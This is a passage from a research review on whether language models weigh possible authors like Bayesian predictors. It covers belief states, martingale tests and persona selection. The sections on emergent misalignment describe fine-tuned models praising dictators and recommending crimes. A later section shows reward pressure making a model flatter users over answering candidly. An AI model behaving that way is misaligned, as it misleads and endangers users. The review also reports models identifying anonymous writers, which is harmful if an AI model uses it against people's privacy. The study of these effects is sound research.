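Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, made the comparison exact by using controlled tasks they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". In each task, the right probabilities are known at every step, and there are far too many possible sources for a network to memorise.

In one task, a secret rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. The network is given some of the pairs and must predict the output for a new input. The best prediction gives equal probability to every output not yet used, so after 16 pairs there are four candidates and the entropy is 2 bits. A Transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within 0.003 bits of the right entropy on average over 2,000 new rules. Two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probabilities directly. On new inputs,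 the network misplaced about 2.7% of the probability.

This match is impressive, but the task has an easy shortcut. A program can get the exact answer by ruling out outputs that have already been used, without considering any of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 possible rules. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to the function the network computes.

Another task has no such simple shortcut. Each sequence begins with a description of a new hidden Markov model with five states, and the network has to keep revising the probability of each state to predict the next symbol. On sequences with 20 predictions, the length used in training, a Transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits. It rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 predictions and 0.029 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a version without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at 20 predictions but 1.79 bits at 50. A network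 can therefore closely match the exact answer throughout its training range without having learned a rule that works on longer sequences.

They found that an LSTM learned to cross off outputs but had an error of 0.41 bits on the hidden Markov models, and they conclude that LSTMs cannot track a source whose state changes. This conclusion is too broad, because an LSTM did best in Xie and colleagues' experiment, which also used hidden Markov models. That LSTM could learn five fixed sources during training. The one with the 0.41-bit error had to read the description of a new source in each sequence, and its difficulty may have been in using that description rather than in tracking the state.

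### Choosing between kinds of source

Readers of real text rarely know even what kind of source produced it. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests whether a network can weigh whole classes of rules. In the first task, the inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 15. Half of the sequences use a rotation, which adds a fixed number to every input and starts again from 0 after 15. The other half pair inputs and outputs arbitrarily.

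The first pair fits some rotation whatever it is. If the rule is a rotation, this pair determines all the others. If the rule is arbitrary, the second pair has only one chance in 15 of agreeing with the same rotation, and the third has one in 14. As long as the pairs fit a rotation, the exact answers are:

| Pairs seen | Odds in favour of a rotation | Weight of the rotations | Probability of the output a rotation predicts next |
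|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 15 to 1 | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 210 to 1 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 2,730 to 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9997 |

The two classes start with equal weight. The rotations gain weight so quickly because there are only 16 of them, and they make definite predictions where the arbitrary rules spread their probability over many outcomes.

Because the two classes are fixed in advance, the weight a network effectively gives each one can be calculated from its output. After two pairs, 14 outputs remain. If the network gives the rotation's output a probability of 0.942, its weight w on the rotation satisfies w + (1 − w)/14 = 0.942, so w is 0.938. Dalal and colleagues trained a Transformer with 2.8 million parameters and found an average error of 0.04 in this weight and 0.12 bits in the entropy. When a pair contradicted the rotation, the network stopped using it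 in a single step. A network with 152 million parameters had an entropy error of 0.005 bits.

The networks failed when the researchers gave the 16 numbers new names in every sequence, even though each sequence began with a key to the names. An exact Bayesian predictor would use the key and predict just as well as before. The small Transformer's error was 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times larger only reduced it to 1.17. With arbitrary names that stayed the same in every sequence, the error was only 0.009 bits. The networks could learn each operation separately but not the combination. A separate network learned to read the key perfectly, but another that had to read it and then add a number reached only 19% accuracy, where guessing would give about 6%.

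Transformers succeeded with changing symbol names when the rule did not depend on arithmetic. In one such task, the rule swaps inputs in pairs, so if 3 leads to 7 then 7 leads to 3. A network can check this by looking for an earlier match, whatever the symbols are called. The error on this task was 0.009 bits. Transformers also learned to distinguish these swaps from rules that move symbols in cycles of three, although neither class includes the other.

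These experiments show that ordinary training can produce almost exact weighing of sources, but the failure with changing names shows that the network must be able to learn the calculation that the evidence requires. How well a language model weighs sources may therefore vary greatly with the kind of evidence. Dalal and colleagues also gave their tasks to leading language models, whose predictions moved in the right direction but had errors about 55 times as large as the specially trained network's. The researchers treat that ratio as a rough guide because they could see only the five most likely tokens or a small number of samples.

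### Memorised sources and new ones

A network trained on a limited set of sources can either match a new text to one of those sources or estimate the properties of a new source. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied these two responses with urns of coloured balls. Each training sequence is a series of draws from one urn in a fixed collection, and the network predicts the next colour.

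Suppose the collection has two urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 20%, and the rest are blue. After three reds and a blue, the mixture over these two urns gives red a probability of 0.84. Wurgaft and colleagues call this mixture the memorising predictor. Their generalising predictor is the mixture over every possible urn, and it gives red (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. If the draws come from a new urn with 60% red balls, the generalising predictor will approach 0.6 as the draws continue, while the memorising predictor will approach 0.9 because the first urn fits the draws better than the second.

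The memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss, since the training sequences come from those urns. Yet the networks often learned the generalising predictor instead. They memorised when the collection had few urns and generalised when it had a great many. For collection sizes in between, they generalised at first and memorised after longer training. Networks trained on linear regression and on classification behaved the same way.

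Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a contest between fit and simplicity. In their formula, the network's prediction is a weighted average of the two predictors, and the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is. K_M and K_G are the lengths of the two predictors' programs, which the researchers estimated with ordinary file compressors. A larger collection of urns takes more space to store, so K_M increases and the model switches to memorising later. If α is 0.5, doubling the difference in complexity means the switch takes four times as many steps. When the collection covers nearly every kind of urn, ΔL also shrinks, which delays the switch further.

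The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the networks' predictions from 11 training runs. Across 72 variations of the experiments, the formula's predictions had a correlation of about 0.97 with the networks' predictions for urns and accounted for 97% of the variation in them for regression. The formula did worse without the bias toward simplicity. This is good evidence that these networks are biased toward simple methods early in training, although file compressors give only a crude estimate of program length.

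The formula differs from an exact mixture in that the weight it gives to memorising depends on training and stays the same throughout a sequence. If a network were weighing both possibilities, a long series of draws from an unfamiliar urn would shift the weight to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't test this, because they applied the formula only to sequences from the training urns.

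Whether a network's predictions count as Bayesian depends on which list of sources we compare them with. A network that generalises matches the Bayesian predictions almost exactly if the list includes all urns, but poorly if it includes only the training urns. A language model's training text has so many authors that the model probably memorises the famous ones and estimates the obscure ones as it reads.

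### Belief states inside the network

A belief state is a summary of the text so far that contains everything useful for predicting the rest. For a known hidden Markov model, it is the posterior probability of each hidden state. In the earlier example of an alternating source and a fair coin, it is the alternating source's posterior weight and the last symbol. Two texts with the same belief state lead to the same predictions for everything that could follow.

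The natural place to look for belief states is a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In 2024 Adam Shai and other researchers trained Transformers on the output of small hidden processes and found that they could recover the belief state from the activations with a linear formula, a weighted sum plus a constant. The recovered points for different texts formed the same intricate patterns as the exact probabilities.

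A belief state can be very large when a source has several properties. With 20 possible subjects, 10 genres and 5 moods, there are 1,000 combinations, and a full record needs 999 numbers. If the properties are independent, separate records for subject, genre and mood need only 19 + 9 + 4 = 32. If the properties are linked, separate records lose information. For example, when a text is equally likely to be a French recipe or a German laboratory report, separate records give each language and each genre a probability of 1/2. They therefore imply a one in four chance of a German recipe, although the true probability is zero.

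Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether networks keep one joint record of several hidden processes or a separate record of each. They ran five processes side by side and gave each combination of outputs a single token, so nothing in the 432 tokens revealed that there were five processes. A full record of the joint belief state has 242 dimensions, while five separate records have 10 in total. During training, the activations collapsed until about 10 dimensions held 95% of their variation. With a full joint record, reaching 95% would have taken 135 dimensions. Larger networks, which had ample room for the joint record, gave similar results. When Shai and colleagues linked the processes, the networks still learned separate records first and only gradually added the missing information, although the separate records made their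 predictions worse.

If language models do the same, they would not need a separate weight for every possible author, because they could estimate a writer's language, subject and mood separately and combine the results. However, in these experiments, each process's belief state can be worked out from its next-step probabilities and vice versa. A network has to calculate those probabilities to predict the next token, so the experiments do not show that it also stores information about the source that matters only for later tokens.

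### Combining evidence about a hidden cause

Finding a belief state in the activations shows that the information is available, but the network might not use it. To test this, researchers change the activations and check whether the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires.

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) did this with 45 Transformers of 4,051 parameters each. The training text consists of groups of three tokens, which represent a cause and its two effects in random order. Each can be positive or negative. An effect agrees with its cause 80% of the time in one of the three contexts, and 70% or 90% of the time in the other two.

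At 80%, one positive effect makes the odds of a positive cause 4 to 1. Two positive effects make them 16 to 1, and one positive and one negative effect make them even. Each effect raises or lowers the log odds by 2 bits.

Mohammadpour and Franke removed from training, for one context in each network, every case in which the network would predict the cause after both effects. To handle these cases, the network had to apply what it had learned from the other two contexts. It did much better than a random baseline, but its error was about ten times its overall average. Its log odds were right after one effect but too small after two effects that agreed.

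The activations explain the shortfall. After the attention layer, one direction in the activations records whether the evidence is positive, negative or balanced, but not how many effects have appeared. The doubling comes from a later step that rescales the activations to a standard size. When two tokens have appeared, the parts that record which ones partly cancel, so the activations are smaller and the rescaling enlarges the evidence. In the held-out context, the activations shrank by only about two thirds of the usual amount, so the evidence grew too little.

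Mohammadpour and Franke then pushed the activations along the evidence direction. The predictions for the cause and for the unseen second effect changed together, in nearly the proportion that Bayes' rule gives. For example, if each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, a change that makes a positive cause 80% probable should make the second effect positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This is strong evidence that these networks use an estimate of the hidden cause, but Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that the results do not transfer directly to large models.

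Some related evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained on natural text. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) gave it sequences of coin tosses. A linear formula recovered the number of heads and the length of the sequence almost perfectly from the model's activations. They then copied a small, selected part of the activations from one prompt to another with different counts. This moved the second prompt's prediction 85% to 88% of the way to the first's, while copying random parts of the same size had no such effect. So the model stores and uses the counts, which are all it needs to predict the next toss. The KT estimator also predicts from the counts alone, so the model could do this without a weight for any particular coin.

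### Prompts and steering as changes in log odds

Developers can also change a language model's behaviour with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations while it runs. In 2025 Eric Bigelow and colleagues proposed a Bayesian account of both steering and prompting, in which examples in a prompt add evidence to the log odds between possible authors, while steering works like a change to their prior odds.

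Suppose a behaviour starts with odds of 1 to 1,024, or −10 bits, and each example in the prompt adds 1 bit. Its probability is 20% after eight examples, 50% after ten and 80% after twelve, so it barely changes over the first several examples and then rises fairly suddenly. If steering adds 6 bits, the behaviour reaches the same probabilities after two, four and six examples.

The account predicts that a given amount of steering will replace the same number of examples anywhere on the curve. A good fit would still be weak evidence that the model weighs sources, because any system that adds up influences and converts the total into a probability, including a simple spam filter, produces the same S-shaped curve. Mohammadpour and Franke's experiment was more demanding because one change to the activations had to produce the right changes in two different predictions.

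### The martingale test

When nobody can list a language model's training sources, researchers can still check whether its predictions are coherent. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company uses a language model to fill in the other 50 many times, and stops the trial if the generated results look poor. The order of the patients doesn't matter, so the model's forecast for patient 51 should equal its forecast for patient 100. Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property.

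It also means that imagined results should not change the forecast on average. Suppose three of the first four patients recovered. A predictor that counts recoveries, with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added, gives the next patient a probability of 4/6, or 0.667. If it imagines a recovery, the forecast for the patient after that rises to 5/7, and if it imagines a failure, the forecast falls to 4/7. The average is

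2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

as it should be. Now take a predictor that overreacts to its own imagined successes, so that the forecast rises to 0.8 or falls to 0.6. The average is 0.733, and the predictor has become more optimistic without receiving any new information.

Falck and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Given 50 simulated results with two possible outcomes, most models passed the test when they continued the sequence for 25 steps, though GPT-4 failed in two of three cases. Failures were more common over 100 steps. Most models also failed clearly with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a task about symptoms and disease written in ordinary language. GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few data, and its uncertainty shrank more slowly than it should have as it received more data.

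Small errors accumulate when a model continues from its own output. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% within 25 steps and 63% within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short continuations and looked for violations too large for such errors to explain. They suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model. All these models are now several generations old.

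The violations are a serious problem for anyone who wants to simulate patients. They show that these models are not exact Bayesian predictors of data whose order does not matter. They don't rule out Bayesian weighing of authors in general, because order matters in what many authors write. In the earlier mixture of an alternating source and a fair coin, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the exact probability of a 0 after a text that ends in 1 is 0.95 for the next symbol and 0.05 for the one after that. This predictor is Bayesian, but it fails the martingale test because one of its possible authors alternates. A language model is trained on many texts in which position matters, and it may give some weight to such authors even when the prompt contains independent results.

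### How much the violations cost

Chlon and colleagues accept that order affects language models' predictions, but argue that we should measure the effect in log loss. Suppose the right probability is 0.5, and a model gives 0.6 when the examples come in one order and 0.4 in another. Either prediction adds an average of 0.029 bits of loss. The average of the two predictions is exactly right, so all the extra loss here comes from using a single order. Chlon and colleagues prove that the extra loss is always the sum of two parts, the loss from the averaged prediction's error and the loss from using a single order.

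After 256 tosses of a simulated coin, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than that of an exact Bayesian predictor. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the difference was 0.011 bits. To prevent very large losses, Chlon and colleagues had mixed a uniform guess, with a weight of 1%, into each model's predictions.

They also compared the models with a predictor that uses only the observed frequencies. It gives an unseen outcome a probability of zero, so it does very badly when it has seen only a few examples. With four possible outcomes and one example, the models were more than 3 bits closer to the Bayesian predictor than to this one. After 256 examples, the two predictors were almost the same, so the comparison could not show which one the models resembled more. The models were hardly any closer to the Bayesian predictor than to one that adds an imaginary example of each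 outcome to its counts, which is also Bayesian but has different prior weights.

How much averaging over orders helps depends on the task. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, averaging over 16 orders of the examples reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss by only 0.3% and barely changed its accuracy. When the model answered questions from a set of separate documents, averaging reduced its loss by 0.15 bits per token. On the same task, Llama-3.1-8B's loss fell by only 0.014 bits per token.

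Much of the effect comes from the numbers that encode each token's position in a Transformer. When Chlon and colleagues restarted these numbers for every example, differences between orders fell by a factor of about 21, while the loss rose by 3%. In a task where the first example was special, the same change increased the loss more than fivefold. Removing the position information would therefore make a model more coherent on shuffled data but much worse at text where order matters.

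This reply works for next-word prediction on real data, but not for the simulated trial, in which the model's errors feed into its later predictions. A low loss also does not show how the model makes its predictions.

### Beliefs that settle down

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, extended the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same question many times, with all its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Putting five independent answers from the same model into the prompt removed most of the drift.

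Without these starting answers, the long runs were a poor guide to the model's knowledge. Accuracy on common-sense questions was 50%, compared with 78% when the model answered once in the normal way. With five starting answers, accuracy returned to 78%. Kim and colleagues then trained the model to make its early predictions match its later ones, which reduced the drift further and mostly preserved accuracy.

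The training had mixed effects on the quality of the probabilities. With five starting answers, it cut the gap between confidence and accuracy on the common-sense questions from 0.20 to 0.07. On a set of science questions, log loss rose from 0.76 to 1.28, although normal single answers had an even higher loss of 2.45. Kim and colleagues rightly call the martingale property necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference. A model that chooses A with probability 0.7 and then repeats its choice forever would pass the test even if the correct answer were always B, because the average probability of A is 0.7 at every step.

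### A test with real writers

Nobody can calculate the exact mixture for all natural text, because nobody has a list of its authors, but researchers could make a direct comparison on a smaller collection of real prose. They could train one network on the work of all eight novelists in Stropkay and colleagues' study, without the novelists' names, and compare its predictions with those of a mixture of the eight single-author models.

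The comparison would be imperfect, because the shared network could learn general English from all the books and predict better than any model trained on one novelist. Changing the training data would give a clearer answer. If the researchers doubled Jane Austen's share relative to the other seven, her odds against each of them should double after an opening that any of the eight could have written. After several pages that only Austen could have written, the change should barely affect the predictions. A network that had learned only the average habits of the eight writers would not show this pattern.

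## Using the author picture to explain and predict large language models

Outside controlled experiments, researchers use the author picture more loosely. They ask what kind of writer would produce a given text, and use the answer to explain a model's behaviour or to predict how a new prompt or more training will change it. This works well for some results, such as models naming the writer of an anonymous text, but less well for the effects of post-training, because post-training rewards a model for more than prediction.

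### What the model has to infer

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote a text, and that these inferences shape what the model writes next. One example is an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors write statements from one list, type B authors write from another, and type O authors use both, even where the lists contradict each other. Andreas trained a small LSTM on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labels showing who wrote them.

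A linear formula could then recover the type of author from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. This is about as good as possible. If each token is one statement and the two lists are equally long and share no statements, the highest possible accuracy is 97.9%, because one type O article in 16 will begin with five statements from a single list and the best guess about its author will be wrong. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, the network wrote type A statements 89% of the time.

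A network trained on this encyclopedia has no consistent beliefs of its own. When it writes an article from scratch, it doesn't start with a particular type of author. Each statement it happens to write narrows down the possible types, as the word "titrate" did for the chemist.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) credits a related account to the pseudonymous writer janus and others. In this account, the model is a simulator, and the characters and processes in its text are what it simulates. The same model can simulate a smuggler and the customs officer who catches him, much as the same laws of physics govern both men. Predicting a character's plans doesn't give the model that character's goals. A character's abilities also don't show what the model can do, because, as Yudkowsky argued, predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

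In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think a capable model must represent much more than a single author. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model that predicts a news report well needs to know something about the events in it. They compare the model's task to predicting what a camera will show. The camera is the whole process that turns events into training data, including the software that collects and filters web pages. In this comparison, a prompt is something the camera has recorded, and the model infers which situations could have produced it.

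A prompt only gives the model evidence about where a text came from. Putting "New York Times" above an article doesn't establish that the newspaper published it, because those words also appear on many other pages. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a model may predict the output of another AI system without its users realising. For example, if a prompt calls for work that no human could do, an AI becomes a more likely author, and that AI may have harmful aims.

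In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the picture to chatbots. They propose that a model learns to simulate many personas, meaning characters or types of speaker, during pre-training, its first training on ordinary text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. Their account makes the most definite predictions about training of those discussed here.

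### Recognising writers

Models could infer broad traits of a writer before they could often name the writer. In 2024 researchers gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles. It judged the writer's gender correctly 86% of the time, while always guessing the more common gender would have been right about half the time. It judged sexual orientation correctly only 67% of the time, while always guessing "straight" would have been right 93% of the time. The model seems to have given too little weight to how common each orientation was, which is the information the prior weights should supply.

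Newer models can often name the person who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Their strongest evidence comes from 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews and their writers' names were never public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%.

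Shortening the list of possible authors helped, as Bayes' rule implies. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on 2,000 of the reviews rose from 55% to 76%. It could have scored at most 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

A model can't name a writer it has never encountered. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate how familiar it was with a name, on a scale from 0 to 3, without showing it any text. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3, and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it found the username behind 31% of comments overall, and behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts and comments in that forum over the previous year.

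Part of this ability is knowing who works on what. Given five keywords for each of 34 recent papers about language technology, Opus 5.5 suggested two researchers who worked on the problem. At least one of them was an author for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% when the model had the title and abstract, and to 76% when it read the full text and named an author directly. The full text contains more of the authors' style but also more of their ideas, so the increase from 53% to 76% doesn't measure style alone.

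When the true author is missing from the list, the predictor gives weight to the listed authors who write most like them. The journalist Kelsey Piper described a case in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper as the author of an unpublished draft after reading 125 words of it. When Piper gave it messages from a friend with little public writing, the model named two people from the same online chat group, both close friends of the writer. Friends pick up each other's writing habits, and these two had published more.

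Piper also found that the models' reasons for their answers were often nonsense. One reason was that effective altruists famously love a film that Piper had reviewed. Desai and colleagues found that nearly all the checkable claims in the models' explanations of the conference reviews were true, but a true claim may have played no part in identifying the reviewer.

The confidence a model reports isn't its posterior weight for the author either. When Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. It made confident errors of the kind Corielli calls false authority, naming the wrong person at 80% confidence or more, in only 0.3% of its answers.

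None of this proves that a model uses the writer's identity when it predicts the next word. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 8% of comments by Reddit users it had a little information about when it reasoned briefly, and 38% when it reasoned at length. An identification that takes pages of reasoning can't have influenced the prediction of each word in the comment.

A test of imitation gives more direct evidence. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, asked it to write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written them. It recognised the target from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 familiar users whose real comments it could identify, and for 9 of the 219 whose real comments it couldn't. Opus 5.5 evidently uses some of the same knowledge to recognise a writer and to imitate one, although the test doesn't show whether the imitations would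 fool a human reader.

### Emergent misalignment as a change of character

Emergent misalignment is a surprising effect of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

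Marks and colleagues explain this as an update over characters. Someone who slips a security hole into code that a user needs is unlikely to be a competent, ethical assistant, and more likely to be careless or malicious. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Competent and well-meaning | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Probability of insecure code if the user wants working code | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
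| Weight after one example | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Weight after three examples | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Probability of insecure code if the user asks for insecure code | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight after any number of such examples | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The last two rows show why a different prompt can prevent the effect. All three characters write insecure code when a user asks for it, so the code is no longer evidence about which of them is writing. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on the same insecure code doesn't become broadly misaligned if the training prompts request that code. They compare this method, which developers call inoculation prompting, to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

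Betley and colleagues had found much the same when they presented almost identical code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because if only the code mattered, the result would have been the same in both cases.

The idea also applies to changes unrelated to morality. Marks and colleagues describe a model that, after being fine-tuned to use archaic bird names, stated that the United States has 38 states. Most people who used those names lived in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI in the pre-training text made the assistant behave better, and more descriptions of harmful AI made it behave worse.

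Taken literally, though, the calculation predicts far too large a shift toward the malicious character. In the table, each example favours the malicious character over the careless one by 1.3 bits. After 6,000 examples the difference is almost 8,000 bits, which leaves practically no probability for the other characters. But the real model still gave acceptable answers to most questions.

It could help to add a fourth character who puts security holes in code but otherwise behaves decently. This character predicts the training examples exactly as well as the malicious one, so no number of examples can change the odds between them. If the fourth character starts with four times the malicious character's weight, the malicious character ends with 20%. We still can't read the published 20% as a posterior weight, since a malicious person wouldn't reveal their malice in every answer. Fine-tuning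 also adjusts a network's parameters gradually rather than applying Bayes' rule exactly. Marks and colleagues themselves find the strict view, that fine-tuning simply conditions the model on new evidence, somewhat too strong.

Someone who already knows the result can also easily choose probabilities that fit it. Most insecure code comes from people who know little about security and mean no harm. If the careless character had written insecure code with probability 0.5 and the malicious one with 0.2, the malicious character's weight after three examples would be below 1%, and we would expect a careless but harmless assistant. To make a real prediction, researchers would need to estimate these probabilities from the pre-training text before fine-tuning.

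### Characters inside the network

Measurements inside models give firmer support. Wang and colleagues (2025), as described by Marks and colleagues, found a pattern of activations in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona" feature. In pre-training text, it is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made misaligned answers more common, and weakening it made them less common.

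*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar result for a small group of directions in a model's activations. These directions existed before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on each of four unrelated kinds of harmful data used them. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no harmful training produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

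Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features by searching a million web documents for text that activated them. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from this content reliably made a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on the stories themselves did not.

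The author picture can explain the difference. A villain's speech in a novel is evidence about the villain, or about a novelist who writes villains, while a harmful answer to a user's question is evidence about the Assistant. A simpler explanation is that the artificial examples had the same question-and-answer format as the tests.

Other results don't fit the idea of a single bad character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified themselves as aligned. The second pattern doesn't refute the author picture, because those models could be imitating a hypocrite. But if we can add a new character for every result, the picture explains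 very little unless it also predicts which kind of data will produce which character.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If fine-tuning changed only how much weight the model gives each character, a prompt that asked for a particular character should still produce it as well as before. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that fine-tuning on a character leaves a model's general abilities intact. Both could be right, because a model might lose some control over its characters without getting worse at mathematics or programming.

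### How quickly a model leaves the Assistant

If post-training gives the Assistant a large prior weight, the model should predict text in another voice poorly at first and better as the text continues. G. tested this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model. The model answered a question about looking at the stars while playing a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. G. then measured its log loss on each answer twice, once with the original role prompt and once with a prompt that described a helpful assistant.

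Over the first 20 tokens, the average loss was two to three times as high with the assistant prompt, but the gap had narrowed by the 80th token. G. interprets this as the posterior weight moving from the Assistant to the role as evidence accumulates.

The bound on a mixture's loss allows a more exact test. Suppose the pirate has a weight of one in a thousand after the assistant prompt. Over the whole answer, an exact mixture then loses at most 10 bits more than the pirate's own predictions, which averages to at most 0.5 bits per token over 20 tokens and 0.125 over 80. G. reports running averages, which fall slowly even if the model has fully adjusted after a few words. A better test would be whether the total difference in loss stops growing.

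The evidence is weak for two other reasons. A model that only copied the style of the preceding words would show the same decline. Also, the first token had a loss of 22 to 32 bits under both prompts, which means a probability below one in three million. A model should almost never write such a token, so the format of the text may have differed between writing and scoring.

The main experiment tested whether a model recognises its own writing. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 personas. It then read the summaries, as one of these personas or as the ordinary Assistant, and had to say whether it had written them. As the Assistant, it gave the answer "Me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's.

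G. predicted the Assistant's judgments well by comparing the entropy of the model's next-word predictions when it read a summary as the Assistant and when it read it as the persona who wrote it. The higher the Assistant's entropy was relative to the writer's, the less often the Assistant claimed the summary, with a correlation of −0.81. The same comparison worked when the reader was a professor or a librarian, who write much like the Assistant, but not when the reader was a pirate, a dragon or Shakespeare. For those readers, the best predictor compared the reader's entropy with the Assistant's, whoever had written the text.

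An invented example shows what this might mean. Suppose the dragon's summary has a log loss of 80 bits under the dragon, 100 under the pirate and 120 under the Assistant, and the three have equal prior weights. If the pirate considers only itself and the Assistant as possible authors, the odds that it wrote the summary are about a million to one in favour. If it also considers the dragon, the odds become about a million to one against. When playing the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97.

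When this model judges authorship as a pirate, it seems to consider very few possible authors, although it can play many other characters. G. suggests that the prompt makes the pirate available and the Assistant is available by default, but nothing makes the dragon available. G. calls this explanation speculative, and the evidence for it is correlational. For readers left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual judgments was only 0.47.

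### When training rewards something other than prediction

Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's answers and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. The best possible trade-off gives an answer y the probability

Q(y) ∝ P(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

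where P(y) is the original model's probability, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula looks like Bayes' rule with e^(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly count this kind of training as a possible way to condition a predictive model, though they are unsure whether prediction is the best way to understand the result.

The resemblance matters less as the penalty gets weaker. Suppose a model gives a candid answer with probability 0.7 and a flattering one with probability 0.3, and that flattery earns one point more than candor. With β = 1, the probability of flattery rises to 0.54. With β = 0.1, it exceeds 0.999. Suppose there is also an answer that the original model would give once in a billion times but that earns three points more than flattery. With β = 1, it remains extremely rare, but with β = 0.1, the model gives it almost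 every time.

In that last case, asking who would write such an answer helps little, because hardly anyone would. The scoring system's mistakes are a better guide to the model's behaviour than the authors in its training data.

### Text with no single author

Much of a model's training text comes from committees, automatic logs, or web pages that mix an article with advertisements. These sources all count as authors in the wide sense, so the mixture formula still applies. But a weather station has no beliefs or desires, and an edited report may not exactly express anyone's view. Andreas acknowledges that some text has no communicative intention behind it.

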